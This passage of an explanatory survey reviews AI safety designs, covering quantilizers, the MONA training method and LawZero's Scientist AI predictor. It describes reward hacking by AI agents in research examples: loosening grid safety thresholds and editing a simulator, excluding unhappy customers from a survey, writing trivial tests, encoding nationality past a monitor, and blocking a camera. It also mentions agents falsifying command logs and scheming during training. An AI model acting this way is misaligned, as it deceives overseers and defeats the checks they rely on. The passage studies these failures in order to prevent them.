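The bound limits a quantilizer's risk relative to its base distribution, so the base has to be safe already. Nobody knows how to write down a distribution of harmless actions for a complex task. Jermyn considers instead using a language model trained on human text, prompted to describe how a good person would do the task. But the model might describe the plan of someone who only believes they are good. If one in 1,000 of the model's plans were sabotage, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could choose sabotage 10% of the time.

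A smaller *q* also changes which plans the system reaches. At first these may be plans that an unusually able biologist would write, and further into the tail, plans that would take a more capable biologist than any who exists. Jermyn worried that the search would eventually find text in which the model plays a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. A reader answered that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimise freely, not safer than the model that supplies the base. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the base is safe. The Scientist AI proposal, a design for a predictor with no stake in outcomes, has a separate bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor.

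Randomness provides little protection without a good base. The power-seeking results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers with a uniform base, which treats all outcomes as equally likely. If most of the available outcomes require gaining power first, most of the top 1% may require it too.

Carey identifies a further condition, concerning hidden benefits. Suppose one base action in ten has a hidden benefit of 90 and each of the other nine has a hidden harm of 10. The hidden effects average zero, so the base looks harmless. If the beneficial action has a low score, a quantilizer never takes it and does 10 units of harm every time. When hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the base has a guarantee. When benefits can be large but harms have a known limit, the best guarantee comes from either copying the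 base or maximising, depending on the numbers.

### Plans that build a stronger optimiser

A satisficer might build a maximiser as the easiest way to get a good enough result. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this, because building a maximiser would be bizarre under a human base distribution and the bound keeps bizarre actions rare.

This defence depends on what people do, and in 2026 people often hand work to AI agents. Suppose the base delegates a task to a powerful agent 2% of the time, and delegation has the highest score. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 then delegates every time. The bound still holds, but it only limits the harm to 100 times the base's, and the base now includes the agent's behaviour. A designer could leave delegation out of the base, but that would exclude an increasingly common way of working.

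The problem also arises when a quantilizer improves itself. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its decision rule in the systems it builds. People who write programs to plan delivery routes normally make them search for the best route, so a quantilizer imitating those people would probably write a maximiser too.

### Tests on simple tasks

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that see a false reward in some states of their environment. Its quantilising agent visits every state, then settles in a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose 200 states truly pass the threshold and five others falsely show the highest reward. A maximiser settles in a false one, while the quantilising agent does so about 2.4% of the time. The paper proves that the average loss is close to zero when few of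 the states are corrupt. However, the agent must visit the corrupt states first, so the method does not protect against a catastrophe that a single visit could cause.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, a car between two hills should reach a finishing line quickly, but the reward measures how far right the car is. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the reward measures how far it leans. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey collected between 380 and 3,835 human attempts at each task and trained the quantilizers to imitate the attempts that scored highest on the flawed reward.

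The maximisers exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the true objective in every task, but only the hopping robot's quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the theorem. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer and learns from a sample of the base distribution. With *q* = 0.01, fewer than four of the 380 pinball games remain to imitate.

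These results show that mild optimisation can avoid a known exploit, but they are weak evidence that it adds anything to imitation. Carey's method also needs human attempts that already score well. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a researcher who worked on a related proposal for risk-averse AIs said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build. The later work it lists includes a 2024 series on aspiration-based designs, which give an agent a level of success to aim for instead of a quantity to maximise.

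### Limiting capability when the objective is wrong

More recent theory gives a broader reason for limiting optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

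The paper compares two ways of acting without knowing what people want. A robot with an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold between these two levels. They prove that a fully capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its reward carries at least this much information about what the designer wants:

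(1/*p*) × *K*

Here *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. *K* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible, and so has to supply a long list of safe alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem sometimes requires less, because *K* measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one completely. If *p* is one in a billion, the catastrophe threshold is 0.5 and the term for arbitrary goals is 0.01, then *K* is about 2.3 bits and the total is about 290 megabytes, which is easily achievable. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if safe outcomes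 are extraordinarily rare. The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, although a second version allows groups of outcomes with the same value. Both versions apply to a fixed reward, and Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward during use as another remedy.

Another theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, supports limiting capability. However little information the reward is allowed to carry, some combination of reward and optimisation level makes the agent do better than the useless but harmless starting point. The theorem requires that some of the harmless starting policies turn out better than others. It does not show how to find the right level, or that the improvement is large enough to matter.

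The limit in this theorem is a penalty for drifting from a starting distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Developers often use a similar penalty to keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. The penalty applies to average drift, whereas a quantilizer limits how much the probability of each action can increase. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 diverges from its base distribution by at most 6.6 bits. Another system with the same divergence could take a one-in-a-million catastrophic action about 38% of the time if the reward were high enough. The quantilizer could take it at most 0.01% of the time.

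## MONA: training an agent one step at a time

The bound on a quantilizer weakens when a harmful plan is spread over several separate choices. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method aimed at multi-step plans. MONA trains an agent on one step at a time and gives a step no credit for the rewards it makes possible later. An overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful each step looks for the rest of the task.

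Suppose an AI agent handles a company's customer service, and its reward is the result of a survey at the end of the week. On Monday, the agent changes the mailing list so that dissatisfied customers no longer receive the survey, which raises Friday's score. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the change more likely to be repeated because it led to a higher score. Under MONA, the agent's reward for the change is only the overseer's rating of it on Monday. An overseer who sees no use in the change will rate normal work higher, even without suspecting manipulation.

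### Hacks that take more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues call it single-step reward hacking when one undesired action earns a high reward, such as a chatbot flattering a user to get a good rating. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, all of them necessary and none sufficient alone. In the survey example, changing the mailing list brings no reward on its own, and poor service brings a low score if everyone receives the survey.

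MONA removes the incentive only for multi-step hacks. The researchers focus on these because more steps give an agent more ways to fool its overseer. The agent can use early steps to tamper with the checks on later ones, or it can end up in situations that nobody has experience of, where the reward is least reliable.

A single step leaves less room for this, and developers can choose how long the step is. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner suggested making the step as long as possible while keeping it too short for the agent to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that nobody could undo. For a very capable agent, that might be a short step.

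### The two objectives

In each state *s*ᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action *a*ᵢ that maximises:

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(*j*−*i*) *r*(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ) ]

The first term is the reward for the current action. The second adds up the rewards for every later step *j*, from the next one to the end of the task. E stands for the average over the ways the task might continue, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA trains the agent to maximise this instead:

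*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the action, and *r*ᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This formula has no sum over later rewards. Setting γ to zero in the first formula would also remove that sum, but the agent would have no incentive to do groundwork. Approval restores that incentive for groundwork whose purpose the overseer can see.

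Both methods can therefore produce an agent that acts with the future in mind. In ordinary training, this foresight comes from trial and error, which finds early actions that lead to high rewards whether or not anyone understands why. The overseer provides it in MONA. The overseer can take a long time to judge a step, ask the agent to explain it, or commission research into its likely consequences, but must not base approval on how the task turned out.

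MONA is somewhat flexible about whether the overseer sees an action's immediate results. For an agent that books restaurant tables online, Farquhar and colleagues recommended letting the overseer see what each click does. Otherwise, an inattentive overseer might approve clicking "Menu" instead of "Book". The overseer would then approve going back, so the agent would waste some clicks but still make the booking.

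The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who in 2014 proposed "approval-directed agents", which are trained on an overseer's approval instead of on outcomes. A related method, process supervision, gives a reward for each step of the work. Some researchers used that name for what is now called MONA, but according to Lindner the term has come to mean scoring each step while still training the agent to maximise the total score. This leaves an incentive for multi-step hacks, because the agent can accept a lower score on one step to get a higher one later.

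### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives, using a diagram with arrows from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. This is true whenever a chain of arrows in the diagram leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of action.

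In ordinary reinforcement learning, all later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the state they depend on. The customer service agent's actions on Monday can still affect Friday's score, but a better score on Friday no longer makes Monday's action a better choice.

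The agent still has an incentive to control the approval, so it may learn to make a step look better than it is. The theorem also assumes that the diagram is correct, and in particular that approval does not depend on later events. It describes what the agent is rewarded for in training, which may differ from what the trained agent tries to do.

### Two tests with a language model

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks, each with two steps, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards for each step. The only difference was that the reward for the second step also affected how the ordinary agent was trained on the first. The ordinary agent was therefore already under process supervision in the newer sense.

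In the first task, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution and then wrote the code. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

The score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. In an invented example that ignores the length penalty, varied tests score 0.9 and the code then passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the code passes all of them. Over both steps, the varied tests earn 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 and the trivial ones earn 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.09 for varied tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so it favours varied tests.

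The models behaved much like this. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward in training, but the MONA agent did much better on good tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

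Filan questioned why MONA worked here. If the scorer had judged only correctness, trivial tests would have scored as well as varied ones, and MONA would have given the agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably rated thorough tests somewhat higher, and that the team had not run a version where it didn't. He considered this realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests strange. The result still depends on an overseer who at least slightly prefers good work, even without knowing what purpose the worse work would serve.

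MONA also did not prevent a single-step hack. In the second step, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Both agents sometimes tried this, but the length penalty kept it from increasing their reward.

In the second task, which was about hidden information, the model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant on the basis of the summary alone. Another model checked the summary and penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

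The ordinary agent scored close to 1 while receiving almost no penalties, which means its summaries carried the applicant's nationality in a form the monitor missed. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change. This is the most direct evidence that MONA can exclude a failure the overseer does not see.

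The monitor turned out to matter little. In one experiment, the team mistakenly reversed its effect, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, which suggests that hidden reasoning can develop even when nobody penalises open reasoning.

The loan task was also easy for MONA. The agent received no reward for including useful facts in its summary, so it might have left them out. Lindner explained that the model could repeat nearly everything, because each application contained only five to ten relevant facts and summaries could be any length. He expected some loss of performance with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also judged whether the summary was complete. He also thought that stronger training might teach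 the second step to pick up accidental traces of nationality in a summary, which MONA would not discourage.

The team built another test, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but it was inconclusive. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this and then went back to competing, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

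### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a simple simulated world to study longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, up to a limit of 50 steps. It can cheat by blocking the camera's view with a box, which lets it push both boxes into the hole.

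The step counts in the table below are invented. The last column uses the reward the researchers intended, which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second.

| Behaviour | Steps | Reward in training | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 8 | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
| Block the camera, push in both | 20 | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

A cheating agent earns more in training than an honest one, however many steps each takes. Even if it used all 50 steps, the cheating agent would earn 1.50, while an honest one always earns less than 1. Ordinary training therefore favours cheating whenever it is possible.

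For MONA, the researchers based approval on a second agent, which they had trained to push in only one box. An action's approval was the reward this careful agent would earn from the resulting position. Suppose the careful agent would need eight steps to finish from the current position. A move towards the hole leaves seven steps, so the approval is 0.93, and subtracting 0.01 for the move gives 0.92. A move towards blocking the camera leaves nine steps and gives 0.91 − 0.01 = 0.90. The MONA agent therefore prefers the first move. The approval excludes the 1.80 available from cheating because the careful agent would not collect it.

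The researchers also trained agents that optimised over horizons longer than one step, up to the full 50, before relying on approval. Longer horizons made cheating more common. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, so the range of horizons that were both safe and useful narrowed but did not disappear. Lindner said he had expected the errors to do more damage. Filan pointed out that people's mistakes follow patterns, so random errors may be a poor model of them.

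When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. But in real use, developers would not know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

In a further test, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, and training with MONA made it stop. The agent already knew the hack, so MONA cannot have worked here only by keeping the agent from discovering it.

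A shorter horizon is not always more cautious. Lindner gave an example in which one path brings rewards of about 1, −10 and 100, and another brings −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. An agent that looks all the way ahead also takes the first path. Similarly, a step that happens to set up a hack may look good in the short term for some other reason. The team found no assumptions it was happy with that would turn the argument for MONA into a guarantee.

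### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer might want to check a step by its results, and Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The hack returned, as the agent soon learned to write summaries that influenced the fixed model according to the applicant's nationality.

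Suppose a neutral summary leads the fixed model to the right decision 70% of the time, and a summary that hints at nationality does so 90% of the time. The approval is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the neutral summary and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the one that hints. The agent still optimises only one step, but that step's reward now includes the result of the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

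1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally, and approves of steps that would help. The agent can then learn only steps that the overseer would know how to build on.
2. The overseer judges how useful a step would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what it does next. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in the main language model tests.
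3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that anything was wrong.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result. The agent can then learn to steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly, as it did with the fixed model.
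5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. This excludes only hacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer passes the final reward back to each step. This is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The list shows that a better-informed overseer can be worse. Filan described a dangerous middle level of knowledge, where the overseer foresees that a step will lead to a high reward but not that the reward will come from cheating. An overseer who knows less does not approve the step because they do not foresee the reward, and one who knows more does not approve it because they foresee the cheating.

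For example, an agent might propose setting up a company whose managers will do whatever raises profits. The overseer can correctly predict high profits without knowing how the managers will make them. Lindner thought this middle level would be rare when people rely on their own understanding, but he agreed that prediction markets could fall into it. He also said the team had no general way to design approval that avoids the problem.

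### A learned overseer

The Camera Dropbox tests used nearly ideal approval, which real overseers cannot provide. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) tried approval learned from examples. One statistical model estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to lead to cheating. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

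| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the Google DeepMind team released, so they are not an independent replication. In the third row, the agent never cheated, but it usually failed to push in any box.

It is hard to tell whether MONA prevented cheating in that run. Heath used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and the agent failed at nearly everything, so it had no opportunity to cheat. With more training, it might have learned to do the task or to cheat. Heath also ran most configurations only once, so chance may have affected the figures.

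The learned overseer also needed labelled examples of cheating to recognise it. Researchers can provide these in a small simulated world where they know the hack, but not for a failure that nobody can identify. Heath's experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to produce useful approval than about unobservable failures.

### The cost of losing Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues write that a move like AlphaGo's baffling Move 37 against Lee Sedol would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. An overseer who cannot see the point of a step will not approve it, whether it is brilliant or part of a hack.

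Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was the best example. When Lee returned to the table, he thought about the move for a long time and did not treat it as a mistake. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to grasp the idea. Some of the openings that Go programs introduced were harder to accept, because their value became clear only about ten moves later. An overseer who looked ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts around 200, might still have approved of many of these openings.

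Lindner agreed that MONA would miss some exceptional moves, but he expected it to reach well beyond human level because people can often recognise good ideas they could not have produced. For example, he said he often approves of students' research proposals that he would not have come up with himself. The same reasoning is the main argument for MONA over imitation, in which an agent only copies what a person does.

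Farquhar and colleagues provide some mathematical support for this. They prove that if approval accurately measures how much reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, because it picks the best action at each step by the expert's own standard. If the approval is based on a perfect expert, the agent matches the best possible agent. Both results concern the reward as written, and neither establishes how far an agent would surpass an ordinary expert. Filan proposed testing this in Go by training a program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes.

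A lower reward is a real loss only if the reward measures what people want. In the coding task, MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. In the loan task, reward fell from almost 1 to 0.4, and all of the lost reward had come from using nationality. The researchers chose these tasks because the rewards were flawed, so the results do not show how much performance MONA would lose in a task where ordinary training works well. Good approval may also be expensive to collect, though Lindner noted that MONA sometimes learned from less data because it found good first steps sooner.

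Chatbot training already resembles MONA, because developers usually reward one response at a time. MONA would mainly reduce capability on longer tasks. Developers might let an agent do research for an hour and judge whether its approach is sensible, instead of letting it work for a day and rewarding the result.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They saw little serious reward hacking at the time and preferred to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where a developer cannot accept even rare hidden failures and does not trust the monitor to find them all. In OpenAI's security tests in 2026, some agents tried to falsify records of their own commands, which makes monitoring look less dependable than it did in early 2025.

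It is unknown how much capability a modern agent would lose if it were trained with MONA. The researchers tried more realistic tasks, but at the time they could not get even ordinary multi-step training to work well on language models. Lindner expected this to be much easier by mid-2025. The core team had moved on by then and hoped others would continue the work, but no later test of MONA on a language model seems to have appeared by December 2026.

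One of the original MONA researchers has since worked on a different remedy, which optimises a model's written instructions instead of its weights (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*). In tasks with flawed rewards, the optimised instructions described the hacks in plain language, and deleting those descriptions made the model behave better while keeping its legitimate gains. This makes hacks easier to find, but someone still has to recognise them as hacks.

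### Planning that training does not reward

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training need not produce a myopic model, and Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Language models learn to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because they learn from text by people who plan. A MONA agent could similarly learn to plan, and the approval it receives in training is meant to encourage it to act with later steps in mind.

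In Ngo's example, as Filan recalled it, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because they expect it to sell well, not realising that it will be propaganda in favour of AI. The agent therefore receives approval for starting a harmful plan, even though it is trained on only one step at a time.

Lindner agreed that an agent like this could earn full reward under MONA. He doubted that training would produce one, because the agent would first have to make such plans, and MONA gives it no incentive to do so.

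Filan answered with a hypothetical case in which small steps are enough to produce a hack. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that leaves the overseer slightly dazed and pleased. The overseer foresees being pleased, counts this in the chemical's favour and approves, so the AI makes the next one a little stronger. Lindner had no argument against the case itself. They disagree about how often a step that sets up a hack will also happen to win approval, and the experiments are too simple to settle that.

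Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent whose goals differ from its reward might take a step that commits its future self to those goals, although training gives it no reason to. Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop the kind of goals that motivate scheming, meaning pretending to be aligned during training to gain power later. He counts training on short episodes as this kind of training if it is meant to produce long-term optimisation. Training with MONA's approval arguably fits that description, since it rewards steps for their usefulness later.

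MONA corrected the Camera Dropbox agent that initially cheated, but that agent cheated openly during training, where honest moves could earn more. An inner optimiser that behaved well until training ended would already receive high approval, so MONA would have nothing to correct.

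## Scientist AI: a predictor with no stake in outcomes

MONA still trains an agent to choose actions, whereas the central part of Scientist AI only estimates probabilities. Given a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it returns the probability that the statement is true. The design comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, who founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero to build it.

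Scientist AI is meant to rule out forecasts distorted to influence outcomes. Suppose an AI advising a hospital on a new drug has a goal that selling the drug would serve. The evidence supports a 40% chance of serious side effects, but the AI reports 30%. An overseer could not tell this from an honest estimate, because the results for one drug don't show whether 30% or 40% was right. Many small distortions could steer decisions without anyone noticing.

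*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version.

### From boxed oracles to a disinterested predictor

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and others had earlier studied "oracles", superintelligent systems that only answer questions. Much of that work was about how to confine a finished system, which might already have goals and use its answers to pursue them. In the formal paper, Bengio and colleagues instead propose confining the AI during training, so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences.

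In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of the actions available to a system, its tendency to pursue goals, and its intelligence. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and limits the other two. Its only action is to give a probability, and its training should give it no preference between outcomes. A simple image classifier trained to report accurate probabilities has no preference in this sense, but it would have one if its training counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

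When the team posted a summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on a forum, one reader objected that this line between agents and non-agents is too sharp. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a player once someone makes the moves it rates highest. Another participant replied that agency is a matter of degree. Training a system for years on a company's share price would almost certainly produce a powerful agent, whereas training it on the accuracy of single answers is much less likely to. This claim is more defensible than saying the system has no agency at all, and it is enough to make the design worth considering.

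### Sorting text into facts and claims

Language models learn to continue lies and sales pitches as well as measurements, because all of these appear in their training text. LawZero's first step is to rewrite the training data so that every record is true. This process, called contextualisation, divides records into two kinds:

- A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proved result. It appears as a plain statement.
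- A communication act is anything else that people have said or written. The record includes who said it, where and when.

For example, Lu and Bengio describe a company that declares its product safe. The record contains the statement that the company made this declaration on a certain date, which is true even if the product is dangerous. The product's safety is a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed directly. The central network, which LawZero calls the Predictor, has to use all the other evidence to estimate the probability that the product is safe.

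*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a hypothetical internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those claims would become more likely to repeat them. The Predictor, trained on contextualised data, would learn from them only about people who believe in a flat Earth.

Contextualisation treats goals in the same way. A story about a robot that lies to avoid being switched off becomes a record that a certain novelist wrote it. The Predictor can learn from this record how a lying robot might behave, but it isn't trained to write as one. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* presents this as blocking one way that models pick up unwanted goals.

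Outside science and mathematics, most records would be communication acts, so the Predictor might learn to treat "x is true" as if it meant "people say x". To prevent this, the formal paper requires training to include "x is true" as a possible explanation whenever somebody claims x. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be good explanations because one fact can account for many claims, though they treat this as an assumption to test. If thousands of people in different countries report an eclipse, a real eclipse explains the reports more simply than thousands of separate inventions. The assumption looks weakest where many people repeat the same mistake, because a shared source also explains their claims.

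Sorting facts from claims also requires judgement. The formal paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact, but counts communicated scientific theories as claims. It sets requirements for contextualisation, such as recording a source as a communication act by default, but gives no algorithm that meets them.

### Training towards the Bayesian posterior

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a starting belief on the evidence. The starting belief, or prior, favours simple theories. In the standard version, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. Updating then gives more weight to theories that predicted the data well.

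Suppose two theories explain a set of chemical experiments equally well, and no other theory comes close. Theory A is three bits shorter than theory B, which makes it 2³ = 8 times as probable. The posterior is therefore 8/9 for A and 1/9 for B. According to A, a new procedure is harmless, while according to B it has a 90% chance of causing an explosion. The Predictor should average the two:

(8/9) × 0 + (1/9) × 0.9 = 0.1

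Ordinary training could settle on theory A alone, which fits the data as well as any other, and the network would then predict no risk. The 2025 proposal presents averaging over the plausible theories as a safety advantage, because a guardrail can still block an action that is dangerous under only one of them.

In the formal paper's notation, *P*ₙ is the posterior after *n* records and *Q* is the Predictor's approximation of it. The training objective measures how far *Q* is from *P*ₙ and reaches zero only when they agree on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the model, not on what the answers will cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example because the data are poor.

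### What consequence-invariance forbids

A predictor that can influence events has another way to be accurate. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, forecasts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the match. To remove this incentive, training must be consequence-invariant. No part of it may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or would cause, when people use them. This rules out several common methods:

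- reinforcement learning that rewards results in the world, such as sales or completed tasks
- training on the approval of users or raters, because approval is an effect of the answer
- releasing several versions and keeping the one with the best results, even if "best" means the most accurate forecasts after release
- rewarding an output for its expected effects, as planning methods do.

MONA's approval would also break the rule, because the overseer rates an action by its expected usefulness. Scientist AI's training instead compares predictions with a dataset that developers fixed beforehand. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may add observed consequences to the dataset for a later training run, but they may not choose the next predictor because it caused them. Under the rule, a company could not choose a version because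 customers liked it best.

The formal definition is a symmetry condition requiring that training proceed the same way if two futures that are equally likely under the prior are swapped. The paper illustrates this with a position on a line that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the forecast, kept between 25% and 75%, so a predictor can influence the movement.

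A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer towards position +10, because it would have to push right at both +5 and −5, and its push at −5 must be the mirror image of its push at +5. It could still steer towards 0 by pushing left at +5 and right at −5. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries a situation has, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many exist in realistic cases. They prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. They require the same of the training process, though not of every imperfect predictor it passes through, and they acknowledge that this is difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

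### The Explainer

Some questions are too hard for a single pass through the network. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes statements that would help answer them, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof.

Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the Explainer proposes that the drug blocks a certain enzyme. The Predictor gives this an 80% chance. It estimates a 70% chance that the drug works if it blocks the enzyme and 10% if it does not. The overall probability that the drug works is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. A real system would sample several sets of statements and average the results. It could also show the statements to the user as an explanation.

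In the 2025 proposal, a "world model" generated theories and an "inference machine" answered questions. The Explainer takes over part of the world model's role. Fornasiere and colleagues say it need not be trustworthy, because the Predictor evaluates whatever it proposes. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The Explainer's choice of statements would not affect the answer if the Predictor's probabilities were exact, but they are approximate, so an Explainer that overlooked an important possibility could still make the answer worse.

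### The scaffold, the guardrail and the toxin

The Predictor cannot act by itself. The program code around it, called the scaffold, selects which questions to submit, which tools to use and which answers to release. For the whole system to pursue a goal, developers must write that goal into the scaffold, where people can inspect it.

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin.

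1. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure works.
2. Before releasing this figure, the scaffold requests the probability that the release will lead to a harm the designers have specified. The estimate is 30%.
3. The scaffold also requests the probability of the same harm if it releases nothing. LawZero gives no figure for this, so suppose it is 1%.
4. The scaffold compares the two risks and returns "noprediction" instead of 55%.

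The formal paper compares risks by their log-odds. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The excess here is:

ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75

Releasing the answer therefore multiplies the odds of harm by about 42. The scaffold withholds the answer if the designers set the threshold at 0.7, which corresponds to roughly doubling the odds.

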